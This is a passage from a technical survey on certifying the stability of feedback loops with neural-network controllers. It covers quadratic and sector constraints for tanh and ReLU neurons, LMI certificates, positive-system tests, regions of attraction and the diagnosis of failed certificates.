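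$$w^\top Q\,(v - w) \ge 0,$$

where $Q$ has no positive entry off its diagonal and no row or column with a negative sum. Such a matrix is called doubly hyperdominant. (Their definition has the sign of the off-diagonal entries the wrong way round, but the matrix they derive has it right.) The inequality also holds when $Q$ is not symmetric, so 64 neurons give the solver 4,096 entries to choose instead of 64 multipliers. Nothing more is available without knowing the function itself: every quadratic constraint that holds for all functions through the origin with slopes in $[0, 1]$ is of this form.

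### Why links fail when neurons rest at different points

The link compares the actual inputs and outputs of two neurons. A stability certificate uses deviations from the equilibrium, and the inequality does not generally hold for those deviations.

In the three-neuron network introduced at the start, the first two neurons have equilibrium inputs $1$ and $-1$. Both inputs move by $\Delta x$, so a link between the deviations would force $\Delta w_1 = \Delta w_2$. But for $\Delta x = 1$ the first output rises by 0.202 and the second by 0.762, so the left-hand side of the inequality is $-0.313$ and the inequality fails. A certificate that used this link would not apply to this network.

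Using the actual values does not help either. At the equilibrium, the true inequality has the value $1.523 \times (2 - 1.523) \approx 0.73$, so its multiplier in a certificate must be zero, as with a sector centred at the wrong point. The plain link is therefore useful only between neurons with the same resting input, as in a network without biases whose state rests at the origin.

For tanh there is one more case. The function is odd, so if $(v_2, w_2)$ is on its graph, then $(-v_2, -w_2)$ is too. Reflecting the neuron that rests at $-1$ moves its resting point to 1, and the link

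$$(\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)\big((\Delta v_1 + \Delta v_2) - (\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)\big) \ge 0$$

is valid. In this particular network, though, the local sectors already imply it.

The same mistake is possible when bounding a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Such a bound compares two runs of the network. Suppose one ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1 between the runs and another's goes from $-2$ to $-1$. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the link between these differences has the value $1 \times (0 - 1) = -1$. A stability certificate is a special case of this comparison, in which one run stays at the equilibrium.

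LipSDP is a widely used semidefinite program for Lipschitz bounds. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, give its standard constraints as one slope inequality per neuron, with no coupling. They also prove a coupled inequality that does hold for differences:

$$(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_i\,\Delta w_j \ge 0.$$

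If the two inputs change in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are non-negative. If they change in opposite directions, $\Delta w_i \Delta w_j$ is at least $\Delta v_i \Delta v_j$, and the total is at least $\Delta v_i^2 + \Delta v_j^2$. The authors state the inequality for ReLU, but the proof uses only the slope bound $[0, 1]$, so it also holds for tanh with any resting points.

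It is a weak substitute. On a small network with three ReLUs, LipSDP's standard constraints give a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and adding the coupled inequality does not change it. The complete set of constraints on differences lowers the bound to 1.1817. This matches the largest ratio of output change to input change found among ten million random pairs of inputs to four decimals, so here the complete set removes almost all of the conservatism. But the complete set needs $4^n$ matrix conditions for $n$ ReLUs, and even with three ReLUs the computation took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3.

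### Constraints that only ReLU satisfies

Slope constraints hold for a whole class of functions, which includes the zero function. No combination of them can therefore exclude a network in which every neuron is dead. ReLU has properties that the zero function lacks. Three inequalities describe its graph exactly:

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w(v - w) \ge 0.$$

The first two make the product $w(v - w)$ zero or negative, so the third forces either $w = 0$ or $w = v$.

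The first two inequalities are linear, and a quadratic certificate around the origin cannot use them directly. Multiplying them in pairs gives quadratic constraints, including ones between different neurons:

$$w_i w_j \ge 0, \qquad (w_i - v_i)(w_j - v_j) \ge 0, \qquad w_i(w_j - v_j) \ge 0.$$

In addition, $w_i(v_i - w_i)$ is exactly zero, so its multiplier may be negative.

These products repair the two-neuron ReLU loop that no region size could rescue. Its controller is $u = -0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2$ with $v_1 = x$ and $v_2 = -x$, on the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$. The slope link, like separate sectors, permits both neurons to be off at once. The product $(w_1 - v_1)(w_2 - v_2)$ does not, since with both outputs at zero it equals $-x^2$. Adding four of the constraints gives

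$$w_1w_2 + (w_1 - x)(w_2 + x) + w_1(x - w_1) + w_2(-x - w_2) = -(w_1 - w_2 - x)^2.$$

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so $w_1 - w_2 = x$, the controller is $-0.5x$, and the state is multiplied by 0.6 at every step. With slightly more weight on the last two terms, the strict LMI has a solution. The proof holds globally and does not require intervals.

The products involve actual values, so they suit bias-free networks around the origin, where local sectors for ReLU are no better than global ones. For neurons whose equilibrium inputs are away from the kink, many of the products are positive at the equilibrium and drop out for the same reason as the link.

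### The complete set for several ReLUs

Are there other quadratic constraints on $n$ ReLUs? The paper on the complete set settles this by going through the on/off patterns. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with $+1$ for each active neuron and $-1$ for each inactive one, and let $a$ be the vector of absolute values $|v_i|$. Then

$$v = Da, \qquad w = \tfrac12(I + D)\,a.$$

Substituting this into a quadratic form with matrix $M$ turns it into $a^\top M_D\,a$, where

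$$M_D = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac12(I+D) \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac12(I+D) \end{bmatrix}.$$

The entries of $a$ can take any non-negative values. The constraint is therefore valid exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for each of the $2^n$ patterns, meaning that $a^\top M_D\,a \ge 0$ for every non-negative vector $a$.

Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness, which requires the same inequality for vectors with negative entries too. For example, when both neurons are inactive, the product $(w_1 - v_1)(w_2 - v_2)$ equals $a_1a_2$, which is non-negative for non-negative $a$ but is $-1$ at $a = (1, -1)$. A test that required positive semidefinite matrices would therefore exclude the constraint that made it possible to certify the two-neuron loop.

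Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that only ReLU and its mirror image, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, satisfy every constraint in the complete set. Quadratic forms have the same value at $(v, w)$ and $(-v, -w)$, so they cannot distinguish the two functions. The result extends to leaky ReLU. A certificate can still fail with the complete set, for example because the loop has no quadratic Lyapunov function.

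There are two computational obstacles. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so solvers use a sufficient condition, which requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. This condition is exact for up to four ReLUs but can reject valid constraints for five or more. The greater obstacle is the number of patterns, which is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 ReLUs.

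A cheaper subset uses one copositive matrix $Q$ of size $2n$ for all patterns together:

$$\begin{bmatrix} w - v \\ w \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} w - v \\ w \end{bmatrix} + \sum_i d_i\,w_i(v_i - w_i) \ge 0,$$

with weights $d_i$ of either sign. It contains all the products above, and adding the slope links to it gains nothing because it already implies them. It does lose something against the complete set. In a test loop with four ReLUs and an adjustable gain, it proves stability for gains below 0.699, and the complete set up to about 1.10. The computing times were similar, but they would diverge quickly with more neurons.

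Khalife and colleagues make the subset usable on larger networks by splitting the neurons into blocks of at most ten and coupling only those within a block. A block may span several layers, or it may group neurons of one layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions. The two-layer loop suggests that coupling helps most between such neurons. On the ACAS Xu networks, with intervals from interval bound propagation, describing each ReLU exactly but separately gives an average width of 182.2 for the first output. Coupling in blocks reduces this by about 30%, to 128.2, but raises the solver time per bound from 8.3 to 239 seconds. Khalife and colleagues omit the coupling when bounding the hidden layers, where the improvement rarely justifies the extra computation.

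### ReLU constraints across time

One ReLU at several time steps satisfies the same inequalities as several ReLUs at one step. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore treat $N$ successive steps of the loop as one long step, which leaves the size of $P$ unchanged. Their 2025 paper uses stored past values instead. It multiplies the current $w$ or $w - v$ by a past one and gives each delay a fixed non-negative weight. Each product is non-negative at every step, so their weighted sum is too, and the resulting constraint is hard.

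Both papers test the loop

$$v_k = 0.5\,v_{k-1} - g\,(2w_{k-1} + 0.92\,w_{k-2})$$

with an adjustable gain $g$. The table gives the largest gain for which each method proves stability:

| constraints | $N = 1$ | $N = 2$ | $N = 3$ | $N = 4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slopes in $[0, 1]$, steps combined | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| slopes in $[0, 1]$, stored values | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
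| ReLU, steps combined | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| ReLU, stored values | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |

No method based on slopes alone can certify stability beyond $g = 1.087$, because the function $w = v$ also has slopes in $[0, 1]$ and makes the loop unstable there. The ReLU loop is stable for every $g \ge 0$. Its output $w$ is never negative, so $v_k \le 0.5\,v_{k-1}$. A positive $v$ therefore falls by at least half at each step, and once $v$ is zero or negative it stays that way. So $w$ goes to zero, and the other signals in the loop do too.

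The huge margins in the last row are thus real, and still below the true margin. Combining more steps also eventually gives a large margin, reaching 181.5 for $N = 12$. However, this example makes ReLU constraints look especially effective, because the sign of the feedback makes the neuron switch itself off. In a different example with two ReLUs, the 2024 paper bounds how much the loop amplifies a disturbance. The ReLU constraints improve the bound from 34.4 to 7.6 at $N = 1$, but only from 4.3 to 3.1 at $N = 6$.

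### Several quadratics for one neuron

A sector bounds the graph with two straight lines through one point. Other quadratic inequalities use curves, or lines that cross at a different point, and several of them together can bound the graph of tanh more tightly. Deriving these inequalities by hand is awkward, so Khalife and colleagues fit them to samples and then prove that they hold.

A convex quadratic program finds the six coefficients of a quadratic in $v$ and $w$, including the linear and constant terms. Its constraints are that the quadratic be at least a small positive margin at sampled points of the graph and at most minus that margin at chosen points outside it. The program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Separate quadratics are fitted to different stretches of the curve, some to bound it from above and some from below.

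The proof step uses sums of squares. A polynomial that equals a sum of squared polynomials cannot be negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a representation. Because tanh is not a polynomial, the proof divides $[-20, 20]$ into ten pieces and approximates the function on each by a polynomial of degree seven or, in the flat tails, by a constant. It then bounds the approximation error and establishes the inequality for all values within that bound. The final family for tanh has nine constraints, eight fitted ones and $1 - w^2 \ge 0$.

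They tested it on output ranges for 27 architectures, with 10, 20 or 40 inputs, two, four or six hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. For each architecture, they averaged over 100 networks with random weights. The baseline replaces the nine constraints with two, the global sector $[0, 1]$ and $1 - w^2 \ge 0$. Its output intervals are 38.7% to 94.8% wider. For the largest architecture, the computation takes 378 seconds per network with the nine constraints and 17.6 seconds with the baseline.

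The benchmark doesn't show how much the family would gain over a local sector for each neuron, because the baseline uses the global sector. CORA, a reachability tool that propagates sets through the layers, takes at most 0.13 seconds, but its intervals are between 10.0% and 36.4% wider than those of the verified family.

These results concern output ranges rather than closed loops. A fitted family can help surprisingly little in a stability certificate because, as with the links, any constraint that is positive at the equilibrium gets a zero multiplier. This rules out $1 - w^2 \ge 0$ for a neuron that rests at zero, and the margin in the fit tends to make the other constraints positive at the equilibrium too.

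A family of constraints can also be fitted to pass exactly through the resting point. In a feedforward network, the linear terms must then cancel for each neuron too, or the total would be positive on one side of that point. This leaves each neuron with a weighted sum $q(\Delta v, \Delta w)$ that has only quadratic terms. It is non-negative along every chord from the resting point, so it is non-negative throughout the tightest local sector. Any such $q$ is at least some non-negative multiple of the sector product, and replacing $q$ with that multiple never makes the decrease LMI harder to satisfy. With a quadratic $V$ and constant multipliers, therefore, no collection of constraints on a single neuron's current input and output can improve on its tightest local sector.

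The extra quadratics can still help indirectly, by tightening the intervals used to derive the sectors. They can also help directly in proving that the state never leaves a set. That proof requires only $V(x^+) \le 1$ whenever $V(x) \le 1$, which leaves slack at the equilibrium, so constant terms are not a problem.

The one closed loop that Khalife and colleagues test is of this kind. It is an active car suspension with no neural network, whose actuator saturates at 100 N. They look for the smallest ellipsoid that the state cannot leave, first using a locally tightened sector and then using five verified quadratics for the saturation. The ellipsoid from the quadratics lies inside the one from the sector. For the suspension's own states, the objective, $-\log\det$ of the ellipsoid's matrix, falls from 14.60 to 9.71, which makes the volume about 11 times smaller. The comparison changes both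 the constraints and the function they describe, since the sector describes the clipped-off part of the command and the five quadratics describe the saturation itself.

### Multipliers that depend on the state

The limit on what extra quadratics can do assumes constant multipliers. In *A semi-algebraic view on quadratic constraints for polynomial systems*, Cunis and Pfifer (2024) let each multiplier be a polynomial in the state and the nonlinearity's output, and keep it non-negative by requiring it to be a sum of squares. They also allow $V$ to be a polynomial of higher degree.

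Their example is an unstable two-state plant in continuous time with linear feedback $v$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$. They treat the clipped-off part $w = v - \mathrm{sat}(v)$ as the nonlinearity, where $\mathrm{sat}$ is the clipping function. It is zero for $|v| \le 1$ and follows a line of slope 1 outside. Two sectors describe it, centred at the corners $v = 1$ and $v = -1$ rather than at the equilibrium:

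$$w(v - 1 - w) \ge 0, \qquad w(v + 1 - w) \ge 0.$$

For $|v| \le 1$, the two constraints together force $w = 0$. Constant multipliers lose this precision because the linear terms $-w$ and $+w$ cancel only if the multipliers are equal, and the sum is then twice $w(v - w)$, the ordinary global sector. Multipliers that vary with the state can put more weight on one constraint where $v$ is positive and on the other where it is negative.

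Cunis and Pfifer measure the result by the largest ellipse of a fixed shape that fits in the certified region. The ellipse has level 8.73, compared with 2.99 for a local sector on $|v| \le 3.03$, so its area is nearly three times as large. They do not choose an interval beforehand, because the constraints hold for every $v$ and $V$ limits the region.

The search is no longer a single convex problem, because some unknowns multiply each other. It was solved for a loop with two states and one nonlinearity by alternating between groups of unknowns for 250 rounds. Semidefinite programs for sums of squares grow quickly with the number of variables, and a controller with 64 neurons would add 64 variables.

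## Bounding the whole network by one sector

The per-neuron LMI grows with the number of neurons. The alternative is to ignore the individual neurons and bound the controller's output directly in terms of its measurement $y = Cx$:

$$\Sigma_1 y \le \pi(y) \le \Sigma_2 y \quad \text{for all } y \text{ in a bounded set } \Gamma.$$

The matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ have one row per control input and one column per measurement, and the inequalities hold entry by entry. With one measurement and one input, they define a local sector for the whole network instead of for an activation function. For some plants, the stability test needs only two matrices, each with as many rows and columns as the plant has state variables, however many neurons the network has. The drawback is that the proof must cover every function between the two bounds and can't use any information about the individual neurons.

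Such a sector can be tight. In the two-layer loop of the previous section, the controller as a function of $x$ is $-0.5\tanh(\tanh(x))$. Its gain stays large enough to stabilize the loop up to the true radius of 3.81, while separate sectors with exact intervals certify a radius of only 1.04. With a single measurement, a grid with a safety margin is enough to find this sector, but with many measurements the bounds have to be computed from the weights.

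### Measurements that change sign

The inequality above makes sense only for $y \ge 0$. With one measurement, the two lines swap order at the origin, so the inequalities reverse for negative $y$. With several measurements of mixed sign, the inequalities can fail in either order. For example, if $\Sigma_1 = [0 \;\; 0]$, $\Sigma_2 = [1 \;\; 1]$ and $y = (1, -1)$, both bounds are zero, but the linear controller $\pi(y) = y_1$, whose gains lie between the two matrices, returns 1.

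The correct reading treats each entry of $y$ according to its own sign. With the midpoint $M = (\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)/2$ and the half-width $D = (\Sigma_2 - \Sigma_1)/2$, it is

$$|\pi(y) - My| \le D|y|,$$

with absolute values taken entry by entry. For $y \ge 0$ this is the original inequality.

In *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami assume $y \ge 0$ throughout. They can do so because they study positive systems, whose states stay non-negative if they start non-negative.

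### Building the sector layer by layer

Their construction carries two matrices $L$ and $U$ through a network without biases, such that $Ly \le v \le Uy$ for the pre-activations $v$ of each layer. In the first layer, both equal the weight matrix $W^1$. Each further layer takes three steps:

1. Compute the pre-activation intervals by interval bound propagation from a box of measurements.
2. Bound each activation. If a tanh neuron's interval lies on one side of zero, the chord slopes at its two ends bound $\tanh(v)/v$. For positive $v$, the smaller slope multiplies the neuron's row of $L$ and the larger one its row of $U$. For negative $v$, the slopes trade places. If the interval crosses zero, the output bounds are $-|L|y$ and $|U|y$. Call the resulting matrices $\ell$ and $h$.
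3. Split the next weight matrix into its positive part $W_+$ and its negative part $W_-$. A negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one, so

$$L_{\text{next}} = W_+\ell + W_-h, \qquad U_{\text{next}} = W_+h + W_-\ell.$$

The output layer's $L$ and $U$ define the sector for the whole network. The closed formula in the paper's Theorem 4 multiplies them by the earlier layers' matrices again, and the dimensions do not match, so code should use the recursion instead.

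In the earlier two-layer network with $0 \le x \le 1$, the first-layer slopes lie between 0.762 and 1, so the second-layer pre-activation $3w_1 - 2w_2$ lies between $0.285x$ and $1.477x$. These bounds keep part of the cancellation, and they imply that the pre-activation is never negative. But interval bound propagation gives $[-1.523, 2.285]$ for the same neuron, which crosses zero, so Step 2 replaces the lower bound $0.285x$ with $-0.285x$. After the output weight of $-0.5$, the sector is $[-0.739, 0.143]$, which allows the controller to push the state away from zero. The same happens on every smaller interval, so this construction cannot certify any region for this loop.

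For a neuron that crosses zero and has the local sector $[\alpha, \beta]$ with $\alpha \ge 0$, a tighter rule multiplies the positive entries of $U$ by $\beta$ and the negative ones by $\alpha$, and does the opposite for $L$. In the continuous-time version of the loop, $\dot{x} = 0.1x + u$, the state shrinks when the controller's gain is below $-0.1$, the same threshold as in discrete time. The tighter rule certifies a radius of about 0.86, compared with 0.69 for separate sectors with propagated intervals. The improvement comes from $y \ge 0$, which prevents the two first-layer outputs from having opposite signs.

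With several measurements, the zero-crossing case is hard to avoid. A first-layer neuron with weights of both signs crosses zero on every box that has a corner at the origin and positive width in each direction. If all neurons cross zero, the published rule gives the same sector on every box, which for tanh is

$$\pm\,|W^{q+1}|\cdots|W^2|\,|W^1|$$

for a network with $q$ hidden layers. This is the global bound that Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, had already derived. It includes the zero controller, so it can only certify plants that are stable without control, like the one in their example.

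### Why two gains are enough for a positive system

Consider the loop $\dot{x} = Ax + B\pi(Cx)$, where $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries. The test has two parts:

- $A + B\Sigma_1C$ must have no negative entries off its diagonal (such a matrix is called Metzler).
- All eigenvalues of $A + B\Sigma_2C$ must have negative real parts (such a matrix is called Hurwitz).

Drummond, Guiver and Turner, in *Aizerman Conjectures for a class of multivariate positive systems*, prove that these two conditions imply exponential convergence from every non-negative state if the sector holds for all $y \ge 0$. The proof is short. When a state $x_i$ reaches zero, the lower bound gives

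$$\dot{x}_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i}(A + B\Sigma_1C)_{ij}\,x_j \ge 0,$$

so no state can become negative. The upper bound then gives $\dot{x} \le (A + B\Sigma_2C)x$. Because this matrix is both Metzler and Hurwitz, some vector $v$ with positive entries satisfies $v^\top(A + B\Sigma_2C) < 0$. The weighted sum $v^\top x$ therefore falls until it reaches zero. It serves as a Lyapunov function, and it is linear instead of quadratic.

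Aizerman's conjecture is true in this case, so stability under every constant gain in the sector implies stability under every nonlinearity in it. Checking the two extreme gains is enough, because raising any gain can only raise entries of $A + B\Sigma C$, and raising entries of a Metzler matrix never lowers the largest real part of its eigenvalues.

Both conclusions fail for general systems. A loop with gain $k$ and characteristic polynomial

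$$s^3 + (1+2k)s^2 + (1+2k)s + 0.5 + 8k$$

is stable at $k = 0$ and $k = 1$ but unstable at $k = 0.5$. Even when every constant gain is stable, the state may circle the origin and meet a high gain on one part of the circle and a low gain on another, which can make it grow. A positive system cannot circle the origin, because its states never change sign. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) recounts that Krasovsky found a counterexample to the conjecture with only two states, in which solutions tend to infinity. Drummond and colleagues add that the conjecture can fail dramatically: a loop may tolerate large constant gains and still become unstable under an arbitrarily small nonlinear one. *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lure System with Neural Network Feedback* (2025) describes the positive case as one in which these two tolerances are equal. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited*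 (2022) gives another exception, in which $A$ is symmetric and $B$ and $C^\top$ are parallel.

The test also extends to states of any sign if the sector holds in the form $|\pi(y) - My| \le D|y|$, because the same comparison then applies to $|x|$ in place of $x$. A tanh network without biases is odd, so with one measurement a sector on $[0, \bar{y}]$ also holds on $[-\bar{y}, \bar{y}]$.

For positive systems, the eigenvalue test adds very little conservatism. Drummond and colleagues compared the largest upper slope that different methods could certify on three plants. On one of them, the circle criterion certified a slope of 19.28, Zames–Falb multipliers 89.8987 and the eigenvalue test 89.8999. No method can certify a larger slope, because a constant gain beyond that value makes the loop unstable. The comparison took the sectors of the nonlinearities as given, so it doesn't measure how tightly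 a sector can bound a network.

### Two estimates of the region of attraction

A local sector proves convergence only for trajectories that keep $y$ in $\Gamma$, so the method needs its own containment argument. The example in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* is the unstable plant

$$\dot{x}_1 = -7x_1 + 5x_2 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 6x_1 + x_2 + 2u, \qquad y = x_1 + x_2.$$

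The Metzler condition requires a gain of at least $-3$, and the Hurwitz condition requires one below $-37/29 \approx -1.276$. The network imitates a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and the network's gain $\pi(y)/y$ stays between these limits for $y$ up to $\bar{y} = 12.2$. The layer-by-layer sector gives the same limit on $y$, so the construction is tight for this network.

The first estimate uses the linear function $v^\top x$. The paper's formula allows every non-negative start with

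$$Cx_0 \le \frac{\min_i v_i}{\max_i v_i}\,\bar{y},$$

which here is $x_1 + x_2 \le 5.12$. This is valid because $C$ weights the two states equally, but the formula is wrong in general. Consider $\dot{x}_1 = x_1 - 2\tanh(x_1) + x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2$, with the measurement $y = x_1$. This loop passes the local test for $y \le 1.5$. A start at $(0, 10)$ has $y = 0$ and satisfies the formula, but $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ so far out that it diverges.

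A correct condition follows from bounding $Cx$ by $v^\top x$:

$$v^\top x_0 \le \bar{y}\,\min_i \frac{v_i}{C_i},$$

where the minimum runs over the states with $C_i > 0$. In the paper's example $v = (1, 2.4)$ works, and the region grows to $x_1 + 2.4x_2 \le 12.2$.

The second estimate uses a quadratic function $V = x^\top Px$, where $P$ has no negative entries and proves stability at the upper gain. The algorithm samples points on the boundary of a level set and checks with the actual network that $V$ decreases there. The resulting estimate is the ellipse $V \le 32$, which reaches $x_1 \approx 16.1$. At that point $y$ is well above 12.2, so the sector does not cover the whole ellipse and the estimate relies on the sampled points. The sector alone proves the part with $V \le 18.3$ and non-negative states, because $y$ stays below 12.2 there.

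| region, with $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$ | area | basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 5.12$ | 13 | sector, published formula |
| $x_1 + 2.4x_2 \le 12.2$ | 31 | sector, corrected formula |
| $V \le 18.3$ | 48 | sector, quadratic $V$ |
| $V \le 32$ | 84 | sampled boundary |

The published sector method took 0.0005 seconds, the per-neuron method of Yin and colleagues 1.03 seconds and the sampled quadratic method 5.45 seconds. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report that the per-neuron region was the smallest of the three, but they give no region size $\delta$ for that method, and its result depends strongly on $\delta$. The example also has only one measurement, which favours a whole-network sector.

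### Plants with delays

*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, from October 2025, extends the test to plants with delays and to plants whose matrix entries are known only within intervals. With one delay $\tau$, the loop is

$$\dot{x}(t) = A_0x(t) + A_1x(t-\tau) + B\pi(Cx(t-\tau)).$$

The test now requires $A_0$ to be Metzler, $A_1 + B\Sigma_1C$ to have no negative entries, and $A_0 + A_1 + B\Sigma_2C$ to be Hurwitz. The delay does not appear in these conditions, so one test covers every delay. When matrix entries are uncertain, the positivity conditions use their smallest possible values and the Hurwitz condition uses their largest.

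In the paper's three-state example, every row of $A_0$ sums to $-5$, every entry of $A_1$ is 3, and $B$ and $C$ contain only ones. Without control, the row sums of $A_0 + A_1$ are $+4$ and the plant is unstable. For $y$ up to 4.5, the network's sector is $[-3, -2.44]$, and the upper gain of $-2.44$ lowers the row sums to $-3.32$. If every entry of $A_0$ and $A_1$ can be up to 0.5 larger, the row sums can rise to $-0.32$, which still narrowly passes the test.

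The paper does not give a region of attraction, but we can get one here from the row sums. Suppose all three states have stayed between 0 and 1.5, so that $y \le 4.5$. A state that reaches 1.5 then changes at a rate of at most $-3.32 \times 1.5$, so it cannot go higher. The loop therefore converges from any past trajectory inside this box, for any delay.

The conditions allow the controller to cancel a delayed coupling inside the plant, as it does in the example, but not to apply net negative feedback through the delay. They also require $A_0$ to be stable by itself, so the loop $\dot{x}(t) = 0.1x(t) + u(t-\tau)$ fails them for every controller. No delay-independent proof could exist for this loop, because a long enough delay makes it unstable under any linear feedback.

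As a baseline, Montazeri and Siami adapted the per-neuron method to the same plant. It certified a delay of 0.07 seconds in 2.22 seconds of computing but failed to certify a delay of 0.7 seconds, while the positivity test took about 0.00005 seconds in both cases. The failure is weak evidence against per-neuron sectors. The baseline's printed delay constraint only adds a positive term to an LMI that has to be negative, so the LMI would have no solution for any delay. The code that certified the 0.07-second delay must differ from the printed formulas.

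### Where each method applies

Bounding the whole network by one sector was consistently faster than the per-neuron method across the experiments. In the 2024 comparison, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami's method took 0.000025 seconds for a small network, while the per-neuron method took 0.68 seconds. Computing the sector takes longer for larger networks, but it requires only matrix products, not a semidefinite program.

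The scope is much narrower, however. Positivity limits how strongly the controller may react, even when a stronger reaction would be safe. In the two-state example, a constant gain of $-10$ stabilises the plant but fails the Metzler condition. Systems described by positions and velocities fail the test for every controller. The inverted pendulum's first equation is $\dot{\theta} = \omega$, where $\omega$ is its angular velocity, so the first diagonal entry of the closed-loop matrix is always zero. A matrix that is both Metzler and Hurwitz has only negative diagonal entries, so neither the pendulum nor the car of Yin and colleagues can pass in its usual coordinates.

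Biases also cause a problem because the October construction represents a bias $b$ as a slope $b/y$, which grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero. The construction therefore cannot be used on a region around the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is at $y = 0$, applying the same recursion to the deviations $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$, with offset sectors, avoids this problem.

For a plant with non-negative states and one or two measurements, the whole-network test takes little enough computation to try first. With many measurements or weights of mixed sign, separate sectors are probably tighter, although none of these experiments compares the two methods on such a network.

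## Finding out why a certificate failed, and repairing it

An infeasible LMI does not show that the loop is unstable. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they can fail on a loop that works well. The two-layer loop

$$x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(3w_1 - 2w_2), \qquad w_1 = w_2 = \tanh(x),$$

converges from every start within 3.81 of the equilibrium, yet separate sectors with propagated intervals already fail at a radius of 0.7. Only evidence about the real loop can show instability, for instance a simulated trajectory that diverges. It therefore makes sense to simulate from the edge of the intended region before anything else. If a trajectory diverges, the region is too large and no correct certificate can cover it.

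It also helps to solve the decrease LMI without the containment LMIs, requiring only $P \succeq I$. Containment only limits the scale of $P$, so it cannot make the problem infeasible. If the decrease LMI is feasible alone, the failure came from poor numerical scaling or from an extra constraint, such as a set of initial states that the ellipsoid must cover.

### Check the linearised loop

One check is to replace each activation function by its slope $\varphi'(v_*)$ at the neuron's resting point and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting loop. If any eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle, the equilibrium really is unstable, and the controller has to change.

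If all eigenvalues lie strictly inside the circle and the activations are smooth at their resting points, a certificate exists for a small enough region. Solving again with a tiny region size $\delta$, such as 0.001, therefore checks the code. A failure suggests a mistake, such as a missing bias or a state that is not an equilibrium, unless a ReLU rests at its kink. If the solve succeeds, the next step is to increase $\delta$ until the LMI fails and run the remaining tests just above that size.

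The two-layer loop linearises to $x^+ = 0.6x$, so its failure at a radius of 0.7 has another cause.

### Look for a destabilising gain inside the sectors

Give each neuron a constant gain $\kappa_i$ between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, and collect the gains in a diagonal matrix $K$. The loop is then linear, with state matrix

$$A + B\big(N_{ux} + N_{uw}K(I - N_{vw}K)^{-1}N_{vx}\big).$$

If any choice of $K$ gives an eigenvalue of modulus 1 or more, no Lyapunov function of any kind can certify the loop from these sectors alone. The zero-gain test is the special case in which every neuron has its lowest global gain. With 64 neurons there are too many combinations to try, so a practical search starts with all gains at their lower or upper limits and changes one at a time to increase the largest eigenvalue modulus.

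If there is a destabilising $K$, adding the off-by-one constraint or Zames–Falb constraints for separate neurons cannot repair the certificate. A constant gain between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also satisfies the neuron's slope bounds, since $m \le \alpha$ and $\beta \le L$, so these constraints cannot exclude it. A tighter interval, a constraint linking neurons or a smaller region can help. In the car example, the off-by-one constraint more than doubled the largest feasible $\delta$, so the sectors in the added range cannot have contained a destabilising constant gain.

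Finding no such gain doesn't guarantee that the LMI has a solution. In the three-neuron loop from the start, with the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ and a radius of 1.4, every combination of gains in the sectors multiplies the state by a factor between $-0.43$ and $0.996$, so the loop is stable for everything the sectors allow. The LMI is still infeasible. With $P = 1$, the third neuron's multiplier would have to be above 6.12 when the other two neurons have low gains and below 5.78 when they have high gains, but the same multiplier has to work in both cases.

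### List the neurons by lower slope

Sorting the neurons by $\alpha$ and comparing each value with the tangent slope $\varphi'(v_*)$ helps show which intervals are worth tightening. If both are small, the bias holds the neuron near saturation, and tighter intervals will not help much. If $\alpha$ is small but the tangent slope is large, the interval is too wide. In the two-layer loop at a radius of 1, the second-layer neuron has $\alpha = 0.262$ and a tangent slope of 1, so its interval is the likely cause of the failure.

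A low $\alpha$ does not prove that a neuron causes the failure, though. Replacing one neuron at a time with its tangent line and solving the LMI again shows where a tighter bound could help, but the result is not a certificate. In the two-layer loop, the LMI becomes feasible when the tangent replaces either the second-layer neuron or the first-layer neuron with output $w_1$. The other first-layer neuron, with output $w_2$, has the same $\alpha$, but replacing it leaves the LMI infeasible because the worst case already uses that neuron's highest gain.

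### Try sampled intervals, then extra constraints

Solving the LMI again with sampled ranges can diagnose the failure, though it cannot certify the loop. If the LMI succeeds with the sampled ranges but fails with the computed intervals, loose intervals are the cause. If it fails with both, the next step is to add constraints that link neurons and solve again with the sampled ranges. If this succeeds, the sectors failed because they treated the neurons as independent.

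The table shows the lowest total gain that the constraints allow in the two-layer loop. This gain must exceed 0.2. With one state, the sampled ranges are practically exact.

| radius | computed intervals | sampled | computed, with link | sampled, with link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.1998 | 0.642 |
| 2 | −0.554 | −0.554 | 0.100 | 0.373 |
| 4 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0.050 | 0.190 |

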